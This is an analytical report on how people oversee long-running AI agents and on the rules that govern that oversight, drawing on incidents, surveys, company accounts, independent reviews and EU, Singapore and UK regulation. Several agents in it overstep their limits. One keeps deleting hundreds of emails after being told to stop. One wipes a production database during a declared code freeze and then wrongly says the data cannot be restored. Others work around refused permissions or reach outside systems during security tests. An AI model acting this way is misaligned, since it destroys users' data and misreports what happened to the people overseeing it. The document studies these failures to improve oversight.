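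Yue was following the agent's actions by phone through its messages. Yue sent several messages telling it to stop, but it kept deleting emails. Yue had to run to the Mac mini hosting the agent and shut down its processes by hand. By then, the agent had removed hundreds of emails from the inbox.

Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the summary lost the instruction to wait. The same workflow had run without trouble for weeks on a small test inbox, which made Yue overconfident. Nobody has published a full log that would confirm Yue's account. Wang and colleagues reproduced the same failure in their simulated inbox, which makes the account plausible but shows only that such a failure can happen.

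When Yue later asked whether the agent remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. Yue's question repeated the instruction, so the agent could have given that answer whether or not the rule had been in its context during the deletions. The reply is therefore consistent with the explanation. An agent's account of why it did something is weak evidence compared with the text it was working from at the time.

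Under Passi and Singh's four conditions, Yue had the knowledge and could observe the problem, but could not control the agent from where they were. A typed message works only if the agent reads and obeys it, whereas a stop button that ends the process works even if the agent has lost every instruction, provided the overseer can reach it. Anyone supervising a run from a phone would do well to test the remote stop before the run starts. Stopping the agent quickly would have mattered less if the email account had allowed it to label messages but not delete them.

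The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of good results there were not evidence of what would happen when compaction occurred. A trial run can rule out a failure only if it is long enough for that failure to occur.

### A production database during a code freeze

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, which hosts both the agent and the finished software, and posting about it publicly. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody was allowed to change the software. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the production database, which held the live records of more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

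Lemkin was the only person overseeing the work and could see both the conversation with the agent and the application itself. But the agent ran the destructive command without asking first, so Lemkin had no chance to intervene and discovered the loss afterwards. The freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent, and Lemkin complained that Replit offered no way to enforce one.

There is no good reason to think compaction caused this. Lemkin had repeated the instruction many times, and the agent acknowledged the freeze in its messages afterwards. The agent said it had "panicked" when a query returned no data, but it generated that explanation later, so the explanation has the same weakness as the reply to Yue. From the outside, the agent appears to have had the instruction and not followed it, as in many of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied.

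The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible. Lemkin tried anyway, and the restore worked. An overseer who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data. After an accident, the person in charge should check the backups directly, because the agent that caused the damage may also be wrong about its extent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate the database that agents use for development from the one that holds live data. It would also add a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss but not change anything. Unlike another reminder to the agent, neither change depends on the agent remembering the freeze or on Lemkin noticing a violation in time.

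## Company accounts, fieldwork and surveys: who holds the responsibility now

Lemkin started the run, supervised it alone and had to deal with the damage. Other organisations give some of this work to the maintainers of a code repository, a lead agent that reports to a person, a named business owner, a central platform team or an independent reviewer. Several of these arrangements can apply to the same run.

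The evidence shows fairly well what people do, but rarely whether it works. Companies' accounts come from the people who built the system, and they seldom report how many errors got through. Interviews and surveys rely on people's own descriptions of how they supervise. Fieldwork is a better guide to what they actually do, but it covers very few workplaces.

### The user who starts the run

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 about how they handle agents' permission requests. The questions on oversight went to 107 of them, who could choose several answers:

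| How respondents oversee agents | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits before the agent starts | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

Many people seem to switch between these methods, since 70.1% said they watched more closely when the work was important or risky, which is a sensible way to divide limited attention. But people also watch less closely for reasons unrelated to risk. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver something, they would read none of the code and ship it once it passed a test. Another stopped caring about permission requests because they all looked alike. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and the true share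 may be higher because people don't always notice this in themselves.

Users also have trouble seeing what agents do. Of the full sample, 62.6% sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. One interviewee couldn't tell what subagents were doing or which instructions they were using. Even so, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood how agents behave. Almost half of the interviewees, however, described partial or no understanding. The results may differ because it is easier to select "full understanding" on a form than to explain to an interviewer how an agent decides when to ask permission.

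These users most clearly lacked observation and control, two of the four conditions for effective oversight. Among them, 57.9% wanted a lasting log of the agent's activity and 56.1% wanted finer control over what it could access. Longer logs alone may not help much, because lack of time, tiredness or too much information already led 42.1% to skip the agent's reasoning or stop reading it early.

Refusing a request doesn't always prevent what the person wanted to prevent either. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging with Codex. The agent then stopped asking and tried another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it respected the refusals. In the database migration, an engineer might refuse a request to alter the "payments" table, and the agent might then copy its contents into a new table and alter those. Anyone who wants to rule out the whole approach has to say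 so explicitly.

Agents can also do unwanted work without exceeding their permissions. Another interviewee gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too.

Setting limits in advance should reduce these problems, but people may not set useful ones. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. People who wrote their own rules beforehand blocked less overreach than people who reviewed each action or left the decisions to a model. Participants set most of the rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision. When the requests came, they explicitly approved most of the overreach.

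The survey's percentages are rough. The researchers recruited respondents through personal contacts and social media, and 53% of them worked in Sweden or Brazil. People with strong opinions about permissions may also have been more willing to answer.

### Overseers in a biology laboratory

The laboratory that Passi and Singh observed had advantages that most users lack. Its biologists and computer scientists were testing agents on tasks with known answers, and they set aside time to examine the records afterwards. They also knew the subject well enough to recognise a bad method.

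One task was to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "planted" or "moving". The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described smoothing the leg's speed and counting anything below 20 millimetres per second as planted. A trained classifier could use more information, but Ryo could see the cutoff on a graph and compare it with the movement. The labels are meaningful only while the fly is walking, so the agent has to line up the speeds with a second file that marks the walking periods. An overseer who didn't know this could approve a graph that looked right but showed the fly cleaning itself.

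Ryo accepted that other methods could be valid, but the visible cutoff made the agent's work easier to check. A company migrating a database could likewise move one table at a time and compare the row counts, even if moving everything at once would be faster.

The team also debated how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, and a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the test, making the agent's success partly the researchers' own work. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt used more tokens and cost more.

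Outside a test, giving the agent the solution is acceptable, but someone has to foresee where the agent might go wrong and write the right instruction for each case. If foreseeing and writing these takes as long as doing the task, there is little point in delegating it.

Even these overseers reconstructed what had happened from outputs, logs and traces rather than watching the agents continuously. Passi and Singh found that the information this requires is often scattered across plans, tool calls and memory. Partial success creates more work, because when an agent completes 80% of a task, somebody has to find out whether the rest is routine cleanup or a sign that the agent misunderstood the task.

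Passi and Singh ask whether organisations will recognise this checking and repair as part of people's jobs or leave individual users to do it on top of their other work. The laboratory had made it part of the job because the project's purpose was to evaluate agents. A team that uses agents to save time may not set aside any hours for it.

### The maintainers of a repository: OpenAI's account

Maintainers can reduce the burden on each user by putting rules and checks into the repository, where they apply to every run. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that relied heavily on this approach to build an internal software product, starting in August 2025, without writing any code by hand. Over five months, Codex wrote about a million lines, and the team, which began with three engineers, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed sets of changes). Single runs regularly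 lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

Reading all the code would have taken most of the engineers' time. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each, and each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day. At 400 lines an hour, an engineer would have needed almost six hours a day to keep up. The team made human review optional and moved nearly all review to other agents.

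The engineers first tried to guide the agents with one large AGENTS.md file. Lopopolo gives four reasons why it failed:

- The file took up space in the context window that the task, the code and the relevant documents needed. Agents missed important constraints or concentrated on the wrong ones.
- When the file presented everything as important, agents couldn't tell what mattered and fell back on copying nearby patterns.
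- Rules went out of date. People stopped maintaining the file, and agents couldn't tell which rules still applied.
- Software couldn't easily check a single block of text for missing topics, outdated content or ownership.

The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that works like a table of contents. It points to a folder of documents on subjects such as design, product requirements, reliability and security, and agents open the ones they need. An index records whether each design document has been verified. For complex work, the team also stores a plan alongside the code, and the plan includes a log of progress and decisions.

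Lopopolo stresses that an agent can't use knowledge that exists only in a chat, a separate document or somebody's head. A decision made in a meeting therefore has to go into the repository.

The team automated much of the upkeep:

1. Automated checks test whether the documents are current, correctly structured and linked to one another.
2. A recurring "doc-gardening" agent looks for documents that no longer match how the code behaves, and opens pull requests to correct them.
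3. When a written rule isn't enough, the team turns it into a check that software can enforce. The error message tells the agent how to fix the problem.
4. Other recurring agents look for code that departs from the team's principles and propose repairs. The engineers had previously spent every Friday on this cleanup.

Turning a rule into a check is probably the most useful of these for a long run. The agent sees the rule again each time it breaks the rule, so the rule doesn't have to stay in context after compaction. This works only for rules that software can test.

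The engineers still decided what to build, setting priorities and turning users' feedback into acceptance criteria, and they validated the outcomes. When an agent struggled, they worked out which tool, document or limit was missing and had Codex add it. By the end, an agent could take a feature from a single prompt to a merged change, contacting a person only when the work required judgement.

The doc-gardening agent treats the code's behaviour as the standard, which is reasonable for a description of the code but risky for a rule. Ghimire and Damian's study of broken rules showed that the rule can be right and the code wrong. If an agent had already altered "customer_accounts" in the migration, a gardening agent might rewrite the documentation to match the damage. Somebody who knows why a rule exists needs to review any change to it. Lopopolo reports that engineers can review most of the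 code cleanups in under a minute, but that is unlikely to be long enough to find out whether a rule still applies.

The team also lets agents merge changes with few blocking checks, on the grounds that mistakes are easy to correct and waiting holds up work. Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible in a team that produced less code. How easily people can undo a mistake seems to matter at least as much as the volume of code. Engineers can reverse a bad change to an internal product, but they may not be able to recover a customer's billing records.

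Lopopolo estimates that the product took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand. Hundreds of employees have used it. The account gives no defect rate, no count of outdated documents found or missed, and no figure for how often agents should have consulted a person but didn't. The team was adding tools and checks throughout, so it is impossible to tell how much the shorter file helped. Lopopolo cautions that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment, and that nobody knows yet whether such code stays coherent over several years.

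Maintainers elsewhere may examine agents' work less closely than their formal role suggests. Gao and colleagues, cited by Salerno and colleagues, found that pull requests co-written with AI were merged faster and received fewer recorded comments and reviews than those written by people alone. Some of this could be because the AI-assisted changes were simpler. Maintainers also see only what reaches the repository, so they could inspect the migration's scripts but not a command that an agent ran directly on the database.

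### A lead agent that reports to a person: Slack's account

The Director agent in Slack's security investigations does much of the work of a human team leader. It poses the questions, picks the Experts and decides when the investigation is over, with no preset limit on the number of rounds. It also writes the journal that the other agents work from.

Each journal entry is a decision, observation, finding, question, action or hypothesis. The software adds the time and the stage of the investigation, and the Director can add a priority, follow-up actions and references to evidence. A later agent can therefore tell a working theory from a confirmed fact, a distinction that is easily lost in an ordinary summary.

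In Slack's example, a developer installed a package and set off an alert. The journal shows that, over about nine minutes, the Director identified the event, chose four areas of expertise, recorded that all four Experts considered it a false alarm, and closed the case. The Director also recommended changing the detection rule that had raised the alert.

Only the Director writes in the journal, so a wrong entry reaches every agent. The Critic provides some protection because it can inspect the evidence behind an Expert's claim and the data the Expert had. It also reports up to three important gaps. In the example, it noted that nobody had identified the command that started the installation and that one analyst had searched in the wrong place. But the Critic also uses the Director's journal when it assembles the final timeline, so its check is not fully independent.

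In Slack's account, people mainly read what the system produces. Staff use the Critic's scores to decide which conclusions need scrutiny, and dashboards show how the system is performing. Slack doesn't describe who reads the final verdict, who can overturn it or who approves a change to a detection rule. Its security staff presumably do these things, but readers can't tell from the account how well.

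The scores may also lead staff to review the wrong cases. The Critic put 15.4% of findings in its lowest category, for claims that lack evidence or rest on a misreading of it, and staff have good reason to check those. But it would be more harmful if the agents confidently dismissed a real attack as a false alarm. That finding would have a high score, so nobody would have a reason to open the case. If someone then relaxed the detection rule on the Director's advice, the next attack of the same kind might raise no alert.

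OpenAI's engineers and Slack's staff both rely on agents to flag what needs their attention. This saves a lot of time, but it leaves the agents to decide what people review. Neither company reports testing its agents on cases that should reach a person and counting how many did.

### A named business owner

Someone still has to be responsible for the whole workflow. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* recommends naming an owner for every important workflow. Daria Hvizdalova, head of AI adoption at the automation company Make, told ITPro that a workflow without a named owner shouldn't be running.

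Donna Wilczek of Basware, which sells invoicing software, says that an executive who approves an agent's role is responsible for that design, while an employee who reviews one exception is responsible only for the decision they can actually make. On this view, the colleague on call during the migration would not take the blame for a billing rule that nobody had passed on.

ITPro illustrates the idea with an agent that handles invoices. The agent settles small discrepancies within a limit set by the finance team, and sends unusual cases to a person along with the records. A change to a supplier's bank details goes through a separate check that the agent doesn't control. The owner also watches for signs of trouble outside the workflow, such as a rise in queries from suppliers, which could reveal an error that every approver missed.

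This is an illustration without measured results, and most of the people quoted work for companies that sell business software. A named owner can also be too far from the work to notice drift. The head of the data team could suspend the migration at any time, but wouldn't know that someone had renamed a billing table unless the engineer or the billing team reported it.

Hvizdalova suggests that owners look at how often reviewers approve what the agent proposes, since a 99% approval rate probably means the reviewers aren't really checking. But what the rate means depends on how often the agent is wrong. If 10 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, and one who catches only four of the ten approves 99.6%, almost the same rate. If 100 of the 1,000 are wrong, a 99% approval rate means that the reviewer approved at least 90 wrong proposals.

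The same problem affects the 93% approval rate that Salerno and colleagues cite for permission prompts in Claude Code. It could reflect approval fatigue, or careful users and a good agent. To tell which, the owner needs an independent estimate of the error rate, for example from planted errors or an audit of a random sample.

### How often nobody is responsible

Many organisations have not got as far as naming an owner. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* reports results from Asana and Wharton, and its article on business owners adds a newer figure from Microsoft:

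| Survey | Sponsor | Who answered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asana, 2025 | A company that sells work-management software | 2,025 knowledge workers in the US and UK | A third had no idea whom to contact about an AI problem |
| Wharton, 2025 | A university business school | Enterprises | A third had no individual role accountable for AI |
| Microsoft, 2026 | A company that sells AI assistants | AI users | 86% said they treat AI output as a starting point and remain responsible for their thinking |

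The Wharton and Asana figures measure different things, although ITPro treats the first as support for the second. A company can have a chief AI officer whom most employees have never heard of, or give every agent workflow a clear owner without having such an officer. Together, the figures suggest that unclear responsibility was common in 2025, but not that the same third of companies had both problems.

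These figures probably understate the problem for long runs, because people who know whom to contact about AI in general may not know who can stop a particular agent at 3 a.m. An accountable executive may also have no part in updating instructions or answering alerts.

The Microsoft figure is more recent, but it records what people say about their own habits, not whether organisations have assigned the work. Participants in the experiments on checking often felt confident about wrong answers. Agents may also have spread faster than the arrangements for managing them. In PwC's 2025 survey of 300 senior executives, which ITPro also cites, 79% said their companies were adopting agents, and 17% said they had fully adopted them in almost all workflows.

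In Asana's survey, six in ten workers who managed agents said that confidently wrong output made their jobs harder. If responsibility is unclear and they don't know whom to contact, they can correct each error as it appears but can't get anyone to change the agent's permissions or take it out of use.

ITPro also describes a workplace where responsibility was more clearly divided. The security company eSentire and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, followed 45 security analysts for ten months as they asked GPT-4 more than 3,000 questions. The analysts requested a recommendation in only 4% of those questions. They mostly had the model explain evidence and kept the decisions for themselves. This is easier with a model that only answers questions, because nothing happens until a person acts, whereas an agent may have changed a database before anyone reads its explanation.

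### A central platform team

A central team can apply the same limits to every agent in a company, including agents whose users are careless or whose workflows have no owner. Some practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues trusted agents more because their employer provided safeguards or a controlled environment. One described directories that agents couldn't touch and commands they couldn't run.

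Safeguards of this kind also change how people behave. Three interviewees said they paid less attention to permission requests in a controlled environment, and 82.2% of survey respondents were more likely to grant a permission there. This is sensible when the safeguard covers the potential harm, but a sandbox that protects an engineer's laptop does not protect a shared database that the agent has permission to change.

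Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes the company's safeguards for its own use of its models. Automated monitoring examines records of agents' work afterward. Sandboxes, classifiers that block risky actions, and pull request reviews can stop some harm before it happens.

Central monitoring is best suited to detecting behaviour that would be wrong on any task, such as breaking out of a sandbox, and much less suited to detecting breaches of rules specific to one task. A central team could see that an agent had changed "customer_accounts", but would need the engineer or the billing team to explain why that mattered.

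According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic acknowledged in an October 2026 securities filing that its monitoring doesn't cover every internal and external deployment and may miss misbehaviour that is subtle or spread thinly across many actions. A user who assumes that the central team is watching could therefore be wrong.

### An independent reviewer: METR and Anthropic

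An outside reviewer can check whether a company's confidence in its own monitoring is justified. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports three times in 2026.

The October review dealt most directly with monitoring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what people intend. Their best guess was that the claim was correct as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on trust in the company's safeguards or training.

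They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public report could not have discovered this.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the company's description of its monitoring and did not test the monitoring itself. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers made small changes in response to the company's comments but kept all their conclusions.

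The other two reviews covered the risks of models automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the company provided much more information:

| Review | What METR could use | What METR concluded |
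| --- | --- | --- |
| May | The February report and some non-public material | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| October | The internal version of the August report | The risk was probably low, but the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment |
| November | A private version of the August report and extensive non-public data | The risk was low, but the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

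The table shows that METR could agree with a company's conclusion while disputing the argument for it. An internal team under pressure to release a model might find it harder to raise such objections. The table can't show that greater access changes a reviewer's verdict, because these reviews examined different sections and models.

Preparing for outside review can also uncover problems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models reached real outside systems during security tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, which had gone undetected since January.

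Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Having to give METR a complete set of records led Anthropic to find a gap in its own search, though METR didn't discover the fourth incident itself.

The sessions in these four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to IBTimes UK. The agents had been told they had no internet access, but a partner company had connected them by mistake. An overseer who trusted the written description of the test would also have wrongly believed that the agents were offline.

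Readers rely on outside reviewers, who rely on the company for access. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, about the research METR published in November. McCandlish accepted that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors speed up. However, the terms of the review let METR disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

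This kind of review happens months after the work and covers a company's safeguards as a whole. It could reveal that nobody was monitoring a class of overnight runs, but too late to save the billing tables in any of them. Anthropic has also committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, which could shorten the delay if they can see the work as it happens.

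## What laws, regulators and standards require

METR could review Anthropic's safeguards only because Anthropic let it, but governments can require oversight whether or not a company wants it. European Union law will require human oversight, but only for a limited set of systems and only from December 2027. The UK's financial regulator and Singapore have published guidance that covers agents but adds no new legal requirements.

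### Which systems the EU rules cover

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its main oversight duties are in Articles 14 and 26, which apply only to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 6*, part of an online edition of the law, defines two groups of high-risk systems. The first covers products that need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as some medical devices, and AI components that keep such products safe. The second covers uses listed in an annex, which INNOQ's *Annex III* summarises as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit scoring, law enforcement, immigration, and justice and elections.

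A system with a listed use isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. This exception never applies to systems that profile people. The company that puts the system on the market (the provider) makes this judgement itself and has to document it before releasing the system.

The database migration almost certainly falls outside these rules because moving customer records isn't a listed use. The rules would apply if the same company had agents decide which customers could borrow money. Coverage depends on the system's purpose, not on how long it runs unsupervised or how much it could delete, so a simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even though an agent with full access to a production database is not.

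General-purpose agents complicate this because their makers sell them for almost any use. Under Article 25, a company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can become its provider and take on the provider's duties, including those for design. A team that uses a coding agent to rank applicants might become a provider without realising it. The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with examples of high-risk systems by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) was still open for comment in May.

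The oversight duties were originally due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which National Law Review describes as the first substantive amendment to the Act, postponed them in July because technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready. The dates are now:

| High-risk systems | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
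| --- | --- |
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if their design doesn't change |

A provider that launched an agent in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design stayed the same. But most agents soon change, and replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change.

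If the company is in the EU, Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, already covers the migration because it applies to all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. It used to require companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since July 2026, companies only have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. A general course on AI agents would probably count, but the colleague on call wouldn't learn about the billing tables from it.

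### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 is mostly about design. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build a measure into the system or specify one for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the 2026 amendments, lists five things that the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Each is harder on a run of several days:

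| What overseers must be able to do | Difficulty on a long run |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | An agent that has lost a rule can look as if it is working normally |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Awareness doesn't reveal an error that nothing has flagged |
| Interpret the output correctly | The output includes the agent's own account of its work, which may be wrong |
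| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Nobody can reverse a sent email |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A half-converted database may not be a safe state |

The list overlaps with Passi and Singh's four conditions and shares their weakness of requiring knowledge of the system but not of the task. A colleague who had never heard of the billing rule could meet every requirement on the list.

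The requirement for a safe stop is more useful. Typed messages like Yue's would hardly have met it. An inbox assistant isn't a listed use, but a company could apply the same test to any long run. For the migration, the engineer would need to decide in advance what counts as a safe stop. Agents might convert one table at a time, for example, and finish or undo the current one before stopping.

Article 14 names automation bias, "in particular" for systems that give people information or recommendations for their own decisions. This fits a doctor reading an AI's suggestion better than an engineer whose agent works overnight. The engineer is more likely to miss a problem than to follow bad advice, and in the cockpit experiments, warning people about over-reliance made them less likely to follow bad advice but no less likely to miss problems.

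The provider has to enable awareness of automation bias, but many of the causes of the bias are outside its control. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine what they call an asymmetric division of responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many agents each person watches, how long shifts last and what other work they have. If the attention theory of complacency is right, these decisions matter more than the warning.

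The Act goes further for one use, identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though countries can waive this for police and border authorities. Separate verification is important because pairs in the cockpit experiment did no better than individuals when both people looked at the same screen. The Act has no equivalent rule for an agent about to do something irreversible.

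### What the company using the system must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The 2026 amendments did not change this wording, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

This duty comes closer than Article 14 to covering what the colleague on call lacks. Competence could include knowing which tables are off limits, and authority could include the power to change the agents' database permissions. But the Act doesn't define how much of either is necessary, and deployers can organise the work as they like. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often treat an organisational chart as proof that they have met the duty. A chart could show that the colleague was on call, but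 not whether anyone had told them the rule.

Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed could create a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the basic monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law.

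Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These logs would help someone investigate a failed run, especially if they included the text the model received at each step.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore launched a framework specifically for agents on 22 January 2026. In MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's digital ministry describes it as the first in the world to give businesses a comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote it. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists its four steps:

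1. Assess the risks and limit the agents' powers.
2. Make people accountable at critical points.
3. Apply technical controls throughout the agent's life.
4. Help users take responsibility, through transparency and training.

According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework also covers third-party agents, so the company in the migration couldn't avoid responsibility by using another firm's coding agent.

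Users share the responsibility too. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains that organisations should at least tell users what an agent can do, what data it can access and what the users are responsible for. They should also consider training staff to oversee agents. This guidance is more specific than the EU's general literacy duty. A company following it would probably have to mention the billing tables when telling the colleague what the agents could do in the database.

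The second step suits long runs because people review a few checkpoints instead of every action. In the migration, sensible checkpoints would be before an agent deletes an old table and before the new database goes live. A checkpoint works only if the harness detects that the agent has reached it, and a renamed table might prevent that.

IMDA's description of automation bias fits agents better than the EU's. Fintech News Singapore reports that IMDA describes it as users placing too much trust in a system that has performed reliably. Yue became overconfident in this way after weeks of good results on a test inbox. IMDA has since updated the framework in response to comments from industry. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* reports that the new version covers how to address automation bias and manage the risks of multi-agent systems and third-party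 agents, with case studies from real deployments.

### The UK's financial regulator

In *AI in financial services*, published on 19 October 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes what it has seen firms do well and badly. The publication draws on the FCA's supervision of firms and on tests in its AI Lab, and includes 20 short case studies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) stresses that the examples create no new requirements and that each firm still has to judge what is proportionate for its own use of AI.

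Good practice includes defining clearly who oversees a system and what should trigger escalation to someone more senior. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* adds that oversight should be meaningful and not a box-ticking exercise. Some firms deployed AI before arranging its governance. When problems appeared, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge a decision, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability.

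The FCA also expects firms to be able to explain who oversees their AI from day to day and who is ultimately accountable for it, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). These two roles closely match those of overseer and owner. Mondaq advises firms to map where they use AI. If firms added an overseer and an owner for every agent to that map, staff could look them up at any hour.

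The FCA also found that some firms didn't adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. This problem is especially relevant to long runs. An alert that still lists "accounts_v2" after the rename is a small example.

On 24 November, the FCA followed up with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of firms, technology providers and social media platforms that offer financial agents. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that responsibility stays with the regulated firm and its senior managers, even when someone else supplied the agent. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates and what controls it needs, in real time and under stress.

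This already affects many firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes an October survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents. Most of these agents supported decisions that people made and carried out, so the number of firms that have dealt with agents acting alone overnight may still be small. The firms that answered may also be keener on AI than the rest of the sector.

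### Voluntary standards

Two widely used voluntary documents also cover roles. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organisations document who is responsible for managing AI risks, define the different roles in overseeing AI systems, and have executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority and tell people about them. Companies can have an outside body certify that they meet the standard. Neither document specifies who should do which job, so the company in the migration could satisfy much of both with a single table naming the engineer, the colleague and the head of the data team.

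### The rules applied to the migration

Suppose for comparison that all of these rules applied to the migration, although the EU's almost certainly wouldn't and the FCA regulates only financial firms. They would assign the three jobs as follows:

| Rules | Keeping the instructions current | Noticing drift | Judging the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Nobody by name | The overseers whom the company assigns, with tools from the provider | The same overseers, who must be able to interpret and reject the output |
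| Singapore's framework | Nobody by name, though the company limits the agents' powers and tells users about them | Users, with training if the company provides it | Whoever is accountable at each critical point |
| FCA's examples | Nobody by name | The people who oversee the system from day to day | The firm, with a senior manager accountable for the AI risks |
| NIST and ISO documents | Whoever the company chooses, if it treats the instructions as a controlled document | Whoever the company chooses | Whoever the company chooses |

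These rules assign the job of noticing drift most clearly. They are less clear about who must judge the result, because making someone responsible for an outcome doesn't require anyone to check it. A senior manager could be accountable for the migrated database even if nobody had compared it with the old one.

The AI Act has no specific rule about updating the instruction file that a company gives to its agent. When the Act refers to "instructions for use", it means the manual that the provider gives to the deployer.

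A company might still have this duty indirectly. Article 26 requires deployers to ensure that the input data they control is relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The Act defines input data as data that a system receives and bases its output on, which arguably includes an instruction file. But the phrase "sufficiently representative" suggests that the drafters had data about people or events in mind.

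The provider's manual is a more promising route. Article 14 lets providers specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow the manual. If the manual for a high-risk agent required deployers to name someone to review the instruction file after every change of plan, they would be legally obliged to do so. Providers are well placed to write this requirement because they know how their harnesses load and lose instructions.

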